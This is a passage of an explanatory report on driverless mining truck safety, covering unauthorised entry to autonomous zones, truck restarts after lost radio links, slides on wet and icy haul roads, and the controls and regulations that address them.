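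| Radio call | The controller has agreed to the entry | The driver and the controller |
| Work area | Driverless trucks cannot enter | Software, once a person has locked the area |
| Leaving | Everyone is clear before the area reopens | The person who locked it |

The zone's boundary is mapped in software and marked on the ground. The software stops driverless trucks from crossing it, but can't stop a pickup from driving in. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety prefers hard barriers such as windrows to cones or bollards for closing off roads and restricted areas. A driver can easily steer between two cones. But a windrow takes one machine to build and another to remove, so cones are tempting where the boundary moves every few days.

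Each road into the autonomous zone leaves a gap in the barrier, so a mine with fewer entrances has fewer gates to watch. A boom gate that opens only with a trained person's access card controls entry much better than a sign, but a second vehicle can follow the first through before the boom comes down.

Fortescue admits only trained people in specially fitted vehicles, a spokeswoman told Australia's Mining Monthly. Delivery drivers and visiting mechanics may have neither the training nor the equipment, so they need an escort. The system then receives a position only from the escort's vehicle. If that vehicle's safety bubble reached a hypothetical 50 metres, a van 80 metres behind would be outside it, and only the trucks' own sensors could detect the van. The 2015 code lists escorting among the situations that operators should assess. It also recommends that someone from the autonomous mining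 team brief emergency crews and, where necessary, escort them in.

A vehicle test should confirm that the control room is receiving the vehicle's position, since a transmitter can have power without sending anything. The software can respond when it loses contact with a vehicle it has been tracking. DMIRS (2025), the state's mining regulator under an earlier name, describes two driverless trucks that stopped because nearby vehicles had lost communications. The software cannot respond this way to a vehicle that never had a transmitter, because it never received a signal from it.

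The radio call depends entirely on people. The 2026 road code recommends that drivers acknowledge each message before acting on it and use call signs instead of names. These practices make it harder for a driver to act on permission the controller gave someone else.

Crewed mines have the same weakness. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Haul truck collides with light vehicle in a designated controlled area* (2015) describes a night-shift collision at a single-lane controlled area. Supervisors in a light vehicle watched an empty truck pass through, assumed it was safe to make a brief inspection, and went in without following the entry process. On their way out, they collided with a loaded truck on the ramp.

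Once inside the zone, a light-vehicle driver can lock an area in the system so that driverless trucks can't enter it. According to a study quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the lock worked at Jimblebar except when drivers forgot to set it or pressed the button incorrectly, which left the area open to trucks. A mine could forbid anyone to get out of a vehicle until the display confirms the lock. It could also have the software lock the surrounding area whenever a light vehicle parks. This would keep trucks out even if the driver forgot to set the lock, though it would delay them.

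A software lock has no effect on crewed machines. The 2015 code therefore recommends both physical and virtual demarcation for maintenance work.

To leave, the driver has to check that everyone is back in a vehicle, drive clear and only then unlock the area. The safety bubble surrounds the vehicle, so it doesn't protect a surveyor left behind on foot. According to the code, the 1994 Act required an operator to report any machine that started moving before the "all clear", even if it hit nothing.

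### Two cases from British Columbia

In December 2025 a lube attendant, who greases machines and tops up their fluids, boarded a driverless truck without the required protection, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025). The summary does not name the mine, specify the missing protection or mention an injury. The government classed the case as an incident with autonomous equipment, so the protection was probably meant to keep the truck from moving.

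Before anyone boards, the controller should suspend the truck and the worker should then isolate it, for instance by locking a switch on the truck in the off position. If the truck is only suspended, someone in the control room could release it by mistake while the worker is on board. The NSW Resources Regulator's critical controls for collisions involving driverless machines include isolation, the release of stored energy and a check that both have worked.

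Routine work makes these steps easier to skip. If attendants serviced each truck in a 33-truck fleet once a day (a hypothetical schedule), they would approach a driverless truck about 12,000 times a year. They also could not rely on seeing a driver climb down, as they can with a crewed truck.

In June 2026 two unauthorised vehicles entered an autonomous zone "without the required layers of protection", according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026). If the vehicles had no transmitters, they also had no safety bubbles. They would then have avoided a collision only if a truck's sensors detected them, a person saw them and called for a stop, or they happened not to meet a truck. The summary does not give the distance between the vehicles and the nearest truck.

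Drivers also enter closed areas that have nothing to do with driverless trucks. The Government of British Columbia reported that one light vehicle had entered a restricted area during brake testing and another had entered a blast zone loaded with explosives. A driverless pit adds to the danger because fewer drivers are there to notice an intruder and raise the alarm.

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Health and Safety Bulletin No. 9*, which draws on inspection reports from 2019 to 2022, lists similar lapses among the factors that may have contributed to collisions between heavy and light vehicles. Some mines had inadequate procedures for entering and parking in active areas, including autonomous ones, or poor compliance with those procedures. The bulletin does not say how many mines had the problem.

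Even a rare lapse will recur at a large mine. Suppose that 200 light and service vehicles each enter the zone twice a day, and that drivers enter without protection once in every 10,000 entries (all invented figures). The mine would have about 15 unprotected entries a year. A gate that stopped 19 out of 20 would cut that to less than one a year. Probably no amount of extra training could match that reduction.

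The true rate of unauthorised entry is unknown, partly because reporting rules do not single it out. The 2015 code's table of reportable incidents does not list it. A mine would have to report a resulting collision, but if nothing happened, reporting would depend largely on whether the manager thought the entry could have caused harm. British Columbia published both of its cases without mentioning any injury or damage, so its summaries may include lapses that would not be made public elsewhere.

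### Other standards and rules

ISO 17757 is the international standard for driverless machines. Its current edition is the second, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2024. It sets requirements for the machines, their software and the supporting infrastructure, and gives guidance on safe use. A mine that buys trucks built to the standard still has to decide where to put its gates and who may go through them.

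The NSW Resources Regulator's 2020 guideline is stricter than the Western Australian code. The regulator accepts no increase in risk to workers from automation, whatever the reason for automating. It also warns that driverless machines reduce the risk for some workers but expose others to new risks. Jimblebar's incident record shows both effects. Neither the guideline nor the code settles whether an operator may offset the new risks against the reductions.

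The New South Wales Resources Regulator's *NSW Mine Safety Legislation Considerations for autonomous mining equipment* (2022) also urges mines to contact the regulator at the feasibility stage. At that point, a separate road for light vehicles exists only on the plans, so moving it costs little.

Business Queensland's *Recognised standards, guidelines and guidance notes* lists QGN33, Queensland's guidance note on driverless machines in coal mines. MINE's *Autonomous mining* dates the note to January 2022 and describes it as similar in content to the Western Australian code.

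British Columbia's mining code, by contrast, sets binding requirements for mine managers. The province announced an updated edition in June 2026, saying it would improve safety and modernise the rules. The short announcement does not mention driverless trucks.

Mining companies and suppliers have also written their own guidance, the Global Mining Guidelines Group's *Guideline for the Implementation of Autonomous Systems in Mining* (2019). Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think this guideline, the ISO standard and the Western Australian and New South Wales documents all pay too little attention to how people and the technology work together. The unlocked areas at Jimblebar support their criticism. Even when a code requires a lock, the design of the button and display affects whether a driver notices that the lock has failed.

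### General duties or specific ones

Regulators in Western Australia and Queensland favour risk-based rules, under which each operator assesses its own hazards and chooses its own controls. Peter O'Loughlin, a senior mines inspector in Western Australia, told a conference that this approach allows driverless systems to keep developing, Australia's Mining Monthly reported. He also encouraged a move towards "zero entry mining", which would remove everyone from the working area. Jacques le Roux, Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, said operators should work out controls with manufacturers, and the regulator would then audit them.

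Jason Hill, a safety representative for the Mining and Energy Union, called for Queensland to update its coal mine safety law to cover driverless machines. He was responding to an accident at the Goonyella mine, where a driverless truck reversed into an excavator whose operator had left the cab. Hill wanted clear guidelines on restarting machines and argued that no vehicle should operate "when there is a mine worker on the ground in the area".

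The effect of that rule would depend on what "area" meant. If it meant the whole zone, one surveyor on foot for half an hour could stop 50 trucks. At two 290-tonne loads an hour per truck, that would delay about 14,500 tonnes of rock. If it meant the stretch of road or bench around the surveyor, the rule would require little more than the locks that Jimblebar already used, but drivers would have a legal duty to use them.

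The regulators' argument is strongest for technical details, because a law that fixed a sensor's range or the size of a safety bubble could soon be out of date. The argument is weaker for basic steps such as locking an area before anyone gets out of a vehicle, or isolating a truck before anyone boards it. Those steps would make sense with almost any driverless system, so a legislature could require them without holding back the technology.

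General guidance can also leave out hazards that operators already know about. After two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at Jimblebar in 2019, Mining Technology pointed out that the code's only advice on such weather was a general statement about suspending operations. Each mine therefore has to decide how much rain should stop work.

Specific duties would not guarantee compliance. In both British Columbian cases, protection was already "required" and people went ahead without it. A clear legal duty would make it easier for an inspector to show that a mine had broken the law, but the mine would still need a gate that stays shut and a truck that can't move while someone is on it.

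## Three restarts after lost communications

In three incidents at Australian mines, driverless trucks stopped safely when radio communication failed and became dangerous only when they moved again. In February 2019, a truck at Christmas Creek, a Fortescue iron ore mine in the Pilbara, reversed into a parked one. That December, two trucks at another Western Australian open pit drove off as workers were about to board them. In August 2023, a truck at Goonyella, a Queensland coal mine, reversed into an excavator whose operator had left the cab. Nobody was hurt in any of the three incidents.

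### Christmas Creek: reversing into a truck it had detected

The moving truck's rear corner struck the cab of the parked one, according to AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*, which cites The West Australian newspaper. Both trucks were driverless, so the cab was empty. According to a press account quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the moving truck had stopped when it lost its Wi-Fi link. When coverage returned, its lidar detected the truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed.

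Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system", Burton reported for Reuters. The company added that its driverless trucks had safely travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres since 2012. That distance is weak evidence that trucks restart safely after losing communications, because they covered nearly all of it with a working radio link. The number of such restarts would be more useful, but Fortescue did not include it in its statement.

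Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt the company's account because the Wi-Fi link between the truck and the control room appears to have failed in some way. Gaines may have meant only the trucks and their software, but a driverless fleet can't work without its radio network. Even the narrower claim is questionable, because a lost link explains why the truck stopped but not why it later backed towards an obstacle it had detected.

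One possible explanation is that someone overrode the stop. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues record what mine staff said about such overrides at a 2021 workshop in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*. After a truck stops for an obstacle, a controller can clear it to continue once someone in the field has checked the road. The truck then travels some distance before its detection system is fully working again, and the person who approves the restart may not know how much clearance it needs. If this happened at Christmas Creek, the truck may have worked as designed. There is no public evidence of an override there, and the regulator's published summary of the collision is one sentence long.

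### December 2019: the trucks that had never lost their link

On 29 December 2019, staff sent two workers to recover two stopped trucks. WorkSafe Western Australia gives the order of events but not the times.

| Step | What happened | State of the two trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A trailer providing wireless coverage failed, and vehicles nearby lost communications | Stopped in exception mode, held by the safety bubbles around those vehicles |
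| 2 | Staff thought the trucks had lost communications too, and sent two workers to drive them away | Exception mode, with their last orders still active |
| 3 | Believing that no driverless truck could resume, staff told people to deactivate the vehicles in the area | Exception mode |
| 4 | As the workers moved to board, someone deactivated the last disconnected vehicle | Autonomous mode, with no bubble in the way |
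| 5 | The horns sounded twice | Driving forward |
| 6 | One worker got into a cab and took control; the other moved out of the way | One in manual mode, the other driving past the worker |

The trucks did not need recovering because they still had their radio link and would have resumed work once staff dealt with the disconnected vehicles. The regulator repeated the workers' mistake in its first public summary, stating that the trucks had lost communication. The full report corrected this in May 2021, 17 months after the event.

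From the ground, a truck that has lost communications looks much like one waiting for a safety bubble to clear, because both stand still with their brakes on. Switching off nearby vehicles must also have seemed a sensible precaution, but those vehicles' bubbles were the only thing keeping the trucks stopped.

WorkSafe Western Australia lists three direct causes. The workers tried to board trucks that were not under their control, they did not recognise exception mode, and the deactivation of the light vehicles let the trucks resume. It also lists seven contributory causes:

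- The trucks were in exception mode and not suspended.
- People did not clearly understand how the trucks behave in each mode.
- The radio network had limited backup.
- Staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls.
- The workers did not look at the mode indicator lights.
- Earlier communication problems may have made the workers less alert to danger.
- The trucks did not detect a person about to board.

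### Goonyella: an excavator with nobody in the seat

The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) describes the third event without naming the mine. Communications failed on the haul circuit while a truck was lined up to reverse in for loading. The excavator operator rested the bucket on the ground and left the cab. As the operator was returning to the cab, communications resumed and the truck began to reverse. The operator could not move the boom clear in time, and the collision damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the excavator's arm.

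Australia's Mining Monthly identified the mine as Goonyella and the truck as a Caterpillar. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines told the magazine that the equipment had no defects. The mining union called the incident a failure of safety systems and demanded new laws.

The workshop that Hassall and colleagues ran two years earlier suggests how a truck without defects could hit an excavator. Participants pointed out that the system tracks the excavator's housing but not its stick and bucket, so a loading position that is clear with the arm raised might be blocked with the bucket on the ground. The truck also has to back up close to the excavator to be loaded, so its software can't keep it away as it would from other machines. The inspectorate does not give the arm's position, so this explanation is a guess.

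### Why the restart is the dangerous part

More people may be close to the trucks at the end of an outage than at the start. People keep away from moving trucks, but once the trucks stop, a recovery crew may come out to a stranded one, and an excavator operator may climb down from the machine.

An automatic restart depends on whether the cause of the stop has gone. At Goonyella the link had returned, and in December 2019 the last bubble had disappeared. Neither condition showed whether anyone had walked up to the truck while it was stopped. The truck's order might also be out of date, because it was based on the state of the road or loading area before the outage.

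As with unauthorised entries to the zone, small risks add up in a large fleet. Suppose that each of 50 trucks loses its link twice a week and that someone is close enough to be hit at one restart in 1,000 (invented figures). The mine would have 5,200 restarts a year, about five of them with someone that close. A single outage can also stop several trucks, which may all start moving again when it ends, so a worker watching one could step into the path of another.

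### What a list of broken parts leaves out

In December 2019 the wireless trailer's breakdown only stopped the trucks. Everything that followed worked as designed. The bubbles kept the trucks stopped, deactivating the vehicles removed the bubbles, and the trucks sounded their horns and resumed their orders. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues compare this with the October 2018 ramp collision, in which a worker drove a recovered truck into another's path before its awareness system was fully working. In both cases, people lacked clear information about the state of the machines or did not understand the information they had.

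The researchers conclude that risk analysis based on failures is not enough for such systems. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method, analysts consider how each component could fail and what would follow. For the wireless trailer, they would find that coverage drops, the trucks stop and the mine loses production, and they would probably recommend a spare trailer. They might not consider the deactivation of a light vehicle, because the vehicle does what it should.

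System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with commands instead of components. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if nobody gave it, or if someone gave it wrongly, too early, too late or in the wrong order. In December 2019, deactivating the last vehicle was dangerous only because the controller had not suspended the trucks first.

Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tested these two methods and two others with mine staff in *Predicting Human-System Interaction Risks Associated with Autonomous Systems in Mining* (2022). Nine people from the industry attended the one-day workshop on driverless haulage. In the component analysis, they expected that errors in restarting a truck would mostly result in lost production, because the truck would usually fail safely. In the STPA exercise, they gave high priority to the danger of approaching a truck that someone had failed to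 suspend.

But the participants also identified the hazard of a truck moving off as someone approached it when they used a simple hazard list, the method they knew best. The researchers found no method clearly better than the others and suggested combining them. This somewhat weakens the case against traditional analysis, because a broad discussion of hazards can catch what a component list leaves out.

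The workshop was also a poor test of foresight. It took place on 25 May 2021, the day after the regulator approved its report on the December 2019 near miss, so some participants may have known about the event. Participants tried the hazard list first and STPA last, and could have carried ideas from one exercise to the next.

### Holding a truck until someone releases it

The table judges whether each of the main remedies would have helped in the three events.

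| Remedy | Christmas Creek | December 2019 | Goonyella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the truck before anyone approaches | No, nobody approached | Yes | Yes, if done before the operator left the cab |
| Require a deliberate release | Only with a check behind the truck | Only with a check that the workers were clear | Only with a call to the excavator operator |
| Backup network | Probably | Probably | Probably |
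| Clearer state lights | No | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Detection of people | No | Yes | Yes, with a sensor in the excavator's seat |
| Remote recovery | No | Yes | No |

The workshop participants described a safe way to approach a stranded truck. Someone locks the area in the system and shuts the engine down remotely. Lights on the front of the truck then confirm that the engine is off and the brakes are on before anyone walks up to it. A truck on a slope needs a separate risk assessment first, because it is not parked in a stable position. Participants also warned that when several trucks have stopped, staff may select the wrong one.

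A controller could have suspended the trucks in December 2019 because they were still connected. A truck that has lost its link can't receive a command over the network, so the mine needs another way to keep it from moving.

Caterpillar's *Autonomous Stop (A-Stop) System for Autonomous Hauling* (2012) describes a system in which each person working near the trucks carries a handheld transmitter with a stop button. The transmitter uses a separate radio link and stops every driverless truck within about 300 metres, even if the central software can't reach them. Each truck records which transmitters sent it a stop signal and waits for an all-clear from all of them. Even then, it does not resume its old task, and someone in the control room has to give it a new one.

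Exception mode had neither of these last two safeguards in December 2019. The trucks resumed their old orders, and neither worker had to agree. However, a handheld stop protects people only if they carry it and press it. The hazards listed by the workshop participants included forgotten transmitters and places where the signal might not reach the trucks.

A mine could apply the same principle to every long outage by having the software suspend the trucks until a controller releases each one. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate asks mines whether a restart needs confirmation from operators on the circuit and whether an alarm sounds first. Confirmation is the stronger measure, because an alarm leaves people little time to get out of the way. One person's approval may still not be enough, since the workshop participants warned that someone else could enter the area while a colleague was clearing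 the truck to move.

Checking each truck before releasing it reduces production. In a hypothetical example, an outage stops 20 trucks and a controller takes 30 seconds to check and release each one. The last truck waits ten minutes, and together the trucks lose 105 minutes. If each truck moves two 290-tonne loads an hour, that is about 1,000 tonnes of lost haulage. Managers of a mine with several outages a day would be tempted to let the trucks restart by themselves.

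### Backup for the radio network

Better radio coverage would make these delays less frequent. If two trailers covered the same area, and each was out of action for 1% of the year (88 hours) independently of the other, both would be down together for less than one hour a year. The real gain would be smaller, because a storm or a software fault could disable both. The backup should also take over immediately. If it took ten minutes, the trucks would stop and people would start to approach them before the link unexpectedly returned.

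Coverage has to reach the crewed vehicles as well, because losing contact with them can stop the trucks, as it did in December 2019.

A mine and the supplier of its driverless system can split responsibility for the network. Under the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code, the supplier should set requirements for any communications equipment the mine provides, and the mine should then check that its servers, radios and Wi-Fi meet them. If the mine later moves a trailer or changes its radios, someone has to repeat the check.

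### Lights, sensors and remote recovery

WorkSafe Western Australia wants mines to define the states in which people can safely approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. Mode lights alone don't fully do this, because a worker who correctly reads exception mode still has to remember that the truck may drive off. A light that came on only when the truck was suspended, with its engine off and brakes applied, would be easier to interpret.

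The equipment needed to detect people depends on where they are. A truck needs to detect someone at its ladder as well as obstacles on the road ahead. For excavators, the Queensland inspectorate suggests that mines consider a function that detects when the operator is not seated. The system could then keep trucks out of the loading area until the operator returns. This function would not detect a surveyor or mechanic on the ground, for whom the workshop participants proposed a personal safety bubble.

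Remote recovery avoids sending anyone to the truck. WorkSafe Western Australia asks mines to consider tele-remote operation, in which a person drives the truck from a distance, or "follow me" operation. Tele-remote driving needs a radio link, so it may be unavailable during the outage that stranded the truck. A separate link would solve this, but it would need its own rule about who can start the truck.

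Sometimes the mine should leave the truck alone. If the control room display had clearly shown that the two trucks in December 2019 were connected and waiting for a bubble, staff would have had little reason to send anyone to them.

### Similar events since 2023

There is no known public report of a comparable restart after lost communications between 2024 and late 2026. In the nearest case, a lube attendant boarded a driverless truck without the required protection in December 2025, but the Government of British Columbia mentions neither a network failure nor any movement of the truck. *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* also reports a 2025 incident involving a driverless truck and a shovel at Escondida in Chile, in which BHP said no one was exposed to danger.

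Other cases may not have been made public. The NSW Resources Regulator says mines in New South Wales must notify it of any unintended movement of machinery. The public learns of these cases only if someone publishes them.

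## Slides on wet and icy roads: the British Columbia incident reports

In August 2025, a driverless haul truck at a mine in British Columbia slid about 38 metres from a speed of about 46 km/h and stopped in the opposite lane. The Government of British Columbia reported the incident in one sentence and gave no cause. It publishes a list of mine incidents every week and identifies many of those that involve driverless trucks, which makes the lists a rare up-to-date public record. Slides are the most common type of driverless truck incident in the lists.

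### Thirty-six weeks of incidents

The 36 weekly lists from 8 December 2025 to 16 August 2026 contain 60 entries about driverless trucks or the zones where they work.

| Type of incident | Entries |
|---|---|
| Slide or spin | 28 |
| Fire | 7 |
| Person or vehicle without the required protection | 7 |
| Departure from the lane, with no slide mentioned | 6 |
| Tyre failure | 5 |
| Near miss with a light vehicle | 1 |
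| Other | 6 |

Seven lists from earlier in 2025 add 21 entries, 15 of them slides. They cover the weeks beginning 27 January, 17 February, 4, 11 and 25 August, 15 September and 27 October. These lists overstate the share of slides because most of them were found by searching for sliding trucks.

The entries are rarely longer than two sentences and seldom name the mine or mention the weather. The labels also vary. In that week's list, the 46 km/h slide appears under "out of control", as do incidents with crewed trucks, and a few entries under "autonomous" mention only a haul truck. According to the Government of British Columbia, a mine manager must send the chief inspector an investigation report within 60 days, but the weekly lists don't include these fuller accounts.

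In the other incidents, driverless trucks still put workers outside the cab at risk. In July 2026 a tyre burst on a loaded driverless truck and threw debris about 52 metres towards two light vehicles and three workers, two of whom needed first aid for headaches. Mine rescue crews put out five of the seven fires, and a dozer operator put out another. In a crewed truck, the driver can set off the fire suppression system from the cab, as some did during the same months.

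Two driverless trucks hit rocks. One rock measured about one metre by two, large enough that the truck's sensors should have detected it, but the truck was rounding a switchback and may not have had a clear view. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reported Incidents* (2026) also lists a driverless truck that rolled 34 metres backwards into another driverless truck at no more than 5 km/h.

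### Slides with and without a driver

The same 36 lists contain about 34 slides by haul trucks not identified as driverless. Some of these trucks may have been driverless, but most of them probably had drivers.

| Period | Weeks | Driverless slides | Other haul truck slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–28 December 2025 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 29 December–1 February 2026 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 February–1 March | 4 | 6 | 4 |
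| 2–29 March | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 30 March–28 June | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| 29 June–16 August | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Driverless and other haul trucks both slid mostly in winter. The driverless trucks' slides also came in clusters, with five in the week of 22 December and five in the week of 23 February, according to the Government of British Columbia. In the following week, no driverless trucks slid, but four other haul trucks did. Snow or ice at a single mine could produce such a cluster.

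Among the slides whose length was reported, the median was about 60 metres for both driverless trucks and other trucks. The longest slide by a driverless truck was 123 metres, while two of the other trucks slid 250 and 400 metres.

These counts can't show which kind of truck slides more often, because the province doesn't publish operating hours for either. Mine managers must report the hours their employees work each year, but that total doesn't include the hours driverless trucks run. Driverless trucks had 28 slides and trucks with drivers had 34, so the driverless trucks would have the lower rate only if they accounted for more than 45% of all haul truck hours in the province.

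Even that threshold depends on which slides mines report. Of the 34 slides by other trucks, 24 ended with the truck hitting something, usually a windrow, compared with only five of the 28 driverless slides. Drivers may steer into the windrow on purpose to stop. Harmless slides by crewed trucks are also more likely to go unreported, the same problem as in the Jimblebar study. Driverless trucks would have the lower rate of slides that hit something if they worked more than 17% of the hours.

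Three of the 34 entries for other trucks mention a driver who was hurt or went to first aid, while none of the 28 driverless entries mentions an injury. In the same week as the 46 km/h slide, a loaded truck with two people on board rolled backwards on a haul road, hit a windrow and fell onto its side.

Among the sliding trucks whose load is listed, 18 of the 23 driverless trucks were empty, while 15 of the 18 others were loaded. Empty trucks usually travel down into a pit, often faster than loaded ones climb out. They also carry a smaller share of their weight on the rear wheels, which do much of the braking on a descent. But at least four of the loaded trucks were going downhill when they slid, so the two groups may come from mines with different layouts. The direction of travel probably matters more than the load.

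### How far a truck slides

On a level road, a braking truck stops in a distance

*d* = *v*²/(2*μg*)

where *v* is its speed in metres a second when braking starts, *μ* is the friction between tyres and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres a second squared. This is the braking part of the Western Australian formula in different units and without the gradient. The truck's mass does not appear, because a heavier truck is harder to stop but also presses its tyres harder onto the road.

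The truck in August 2025 was travelling at 46 km/h, or 12.8 metres a second. If it braked to rest over 38 metres of level road, the friction was

*μ* = 12.8²/(2 × 9.81 × 38) ≈ 0.22

That is less than half the 0.47 of a good dry road, on which the truck would have stopped in 18 metres. But the gradient is unknown, and friction would have been 0.32 if the truck was descending a 10% ramp or 0.12 if it was climbing one.

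The next table gives braking distances in metres, excluding any distance travelled before the brakes take hold. The friction coefficient of 0.12 for ice is an assumption.

| Speed | Level, dry (0.47) | Level, wet (0.22) | 10% descent, dry | 10% descent, wet | 10% descent, icy (0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 3 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 79 |
| 30 km/h | 8 | 16 | 10 | 30 | 177 |
| 46 km/h | 18 | 38 | 23 | 69 | 417 |

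On a descent, gravity offsets part of the braking force that friction provides. A 10% slope in effect lowers the friction coefficient by about 0.10, which matters little on a dry road but leaves almost no grip for braking on ice. If the coefficient falls to 0.10 or less, the truck can't stop on the slope.

This explains how a truck moving at a walking or jogging pace can slide a long way. The Government of British Columbia reports that in February 2025 an empty driverless truck descending a ramp at 8 km/h slid about 100 metres into the back of another driverless truck, which was waiting. On a 10% ramp, a friction coefficient only slightly above 0.10 would produce that distance. A crewed truck that slid 400 metres from 33 km/h in December 2025 must also have had very little friction to spare.

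The same calculation shows why driving slower helps only so much. Halving the speed always cuts the braking distance to a quarter, but on a 10% descent, a drop in the friction coefficient from 0.12 to 0.11 doubles it. Nobody can judge friction that precisely from a control room.

### Why driverless trucks lose their grip

A driverless truck's lidar and radar can't measure how slippery the road is, so the truck keeps to its planned speed and first detects ice when its wheels slip. A driver may see ice shining in the headlights, or notice the truck ahead slip slightly, and slow down before the ramp.

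The 34 other slides suggest that drivers also misjudge road conditions. In December 2025, according to the Government of British Columbia, one driver braked with the retarder to avoid a collision at an intersection and slid about 100 metres.

Braking can make a driverless truck slide too. The Government of British Columbia reports that in September 2025 one truck slowed for a proximity alert and then slid. In January 2025, another made an emergency stop from 54 km/h as it left a dump and deviated from its lane. On ice, a false alarm can therefore cause an accident.

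Once a truck has left its path, hard braking can make the slide longer. A tyre has a limited amount of grip for both braking and steering. If the brakes lock the wheels, steering has almost no effect and the truck keeps sliding in the same direction. On most hard surfaces, a locked tyre also grips less than one that is still turning. A skilled driver can ease off the brakes until the wheels turn, steer back into the lane and then brake gently. A driverless truck that brakes fully whenever it crosses the edge of its lane cannot recover this way unless its traction control releases the wheels in time.

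The British Columbia lists don't record what the brakes were doing, so they can't show how often this happens. Having a driver doesn't guarantee a recovery either. After the service brake came on, one loaded truck spun twice and hit the windrow twice before the driver regained control.

In 17 of the 28 slides involving driverless trucks, the truck entered the oncoming lane. A sliding truck can leave the stretch of road reserved for it, so the system has to stop oncoming traffic as soon as the slide begins. A 38-metre slide from 46 km/h lasts about six seconds. An oncoming driverless truck at the same speed on the same surface, reacting after half a second, would need 44 metres to stop. To avoid a collision, the two trucks would have to be more than 80 metres apart when the slide began.

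People in crewed machines may have no time to get out of the way of a sliding truck. The Government of British Columbia reports that in June 2026 an empty driverless truck going down a ramp slid beside a grader, spun round, hit a windrow and stopped in the opposite lane. No one was hurt, but of the slides listed, this one probably came closest to injuring someone.

### Heavy rain at Jimblebar

Wet roads can cause slides even without ice. Loss of traction on wet roads accounts for ten of the 53 Western Australian incident summaries, or 19%, while slides make up 47% of the British Columbia entries. The two shares are not directly comparable because each regulator chooses what to publish, but British Columbia's harsher winters probably raise its share.

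The best-known Australian case happened at BHP's Jimblebar mine at about 11 pm on 16 March 2019, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar*. After heavy rain, one driverless truck slipped into another. The trucks were travelling at 27 km/h and 14 km/h. Nobody was injured, and work resumed within hours, a BHP spokesperson said in AMSJ's *Autonomous mining trucks collide at Jimblebar*.

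BHP blamed the rain for damaging the road surface, and Mining Magazine also attributed the collision to road conditions rather than the control system. This is not very reassuring, because if every component worked as designed, the system was sending trucks along the road too fast for its surface. Either someone had to recognise this and lower the speed limit, or the mine had to stop hauling.

The low speeds did not give the trucks much protection. At a friction coefficient of 0.22, a truck travelling at 27 km/h on level ground needs 13 metres to stop, compared with six metres on a dry road. On a two-lane road 3.5 times as wide as the largest truck, two trucks of that size have only half a truck's width between them as they pass, if the gaps between the trucks and the road edges are the same size. For trucks nine metres wide, that is 4.5 metres.

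A slide can end worse than this if the truck goes over a windrow or tips onto its side. The union at the Escondida mine in Chile reported that a driverless truck overturned there in August 2025 (*Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*), but it is unclear whether that truck had slid.

### Slower trucks and better roads

Controllers can respond most quickly by lowering the speed limit on a slippery stretch, but mine staff have to keep them informed of its condition. In March 2026 the Government of British Columbia warned mines that spring road conditions can change throughout the day. A ramp frozen at dawn may be wet by noon and freeze again after dark, so a limit that was right at the start of a shift can be too high by the end.

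The speed limit also has to come down gradually, to avoid the sudden braking that could make trucks slide at Jimblebar. At a gentle deceleration of 0.1 *g*, a truck needs about 126 metres of level road to slow from 60 to 20 km/h, so the system should begin to slow it well before the slippery stretch.

Slip detection can find slippery spots without waiting for a person to report them. The onboard computer compares wheel speed with the truck's speed over the ground. If the two differ, the wheels are slipping, and the central software could lower the speed limit for every truck behind, which might keep them from slipping too. Wheels also slip briefly on loose gravel or when a loaded truck pulls away, so the system can raise false alarms.

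The Government of British Columbia's three August 2025 lists contain five slides by driverless trucks, including two in the week of 25 August. Either rain or too much water sprayed to control dust could have caused them, which suggests that mines should also review how they use water carts. A mine can water a ramp in patches, leaving dry stretches where trucks can brake, or keep trucks off the ramp until the surface has drained. Using less water means more dust, which reduces visibility for sensors and for the drivers of crewed machines.

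Road upkeep matters more when trucks have no drivers. The Government of British Columbia reports that in January 2026 a crewed truck carrying no load hit a hole in a haul road. Mine rescue had to free the driver, who went for treatment to the back and neck. A driverless truck would have spared that driver, but drivers also feel and report bad roads. Without them, a mine needs more inspections or has to use the trucks' vibration and slip records to find damage. Driverless trucks also follow nearly the same line on every trip, which can press ruts into the road, where water can collect and freeze. If the road is wide enough, staff can occasionally shift the mapped lane sideways to spread the wear.

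Grading removes ruts, and crushed rock or sand adds grip on ice. On a steep, icy ramp, adding grip can shorten the braking distance more than lowering the speed limit. If crushed rock raised the friction coefficient from 0.12 to 0.22, the braking distance from 20 km/h on a 10% descent would fall from 79 metres to 13.

### What the precautions cost in hours

Each of these measures reduces the trucks' working time. The table uses invented conditions for a mine with a 30-minute haul cycle and a single two-kilometre ramp.

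| Precaution | Assumption | Hours lost per truck a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit | 20 km/h instead of 40 on the descent, for 500 slippery hours | 45 |
| Grading and gravel | Ramp closed 20 minutes a day for 120 days | Up to 40 |
| Draining after watering | Ramp closed five minutes, four times a day, for 150 days | Up to 50 |
| Checking slip alarms | Ramp closed 15 minutes, twice a day, for 120 days | Up to 60 |
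| Stopping for weather | Ten 12-hour shifts | 120 |

The speed limit slows only the descent, which takes six minutes at 20 km/h instead of three. The cycle therefore lengthens only from 30 minutes to 33, and the truck makes 9% fewer trips while the limit applies. The closures reduce production by less than the maximum if some trucks are being loaded or dumping at the time, or if the mine has a second ramp.

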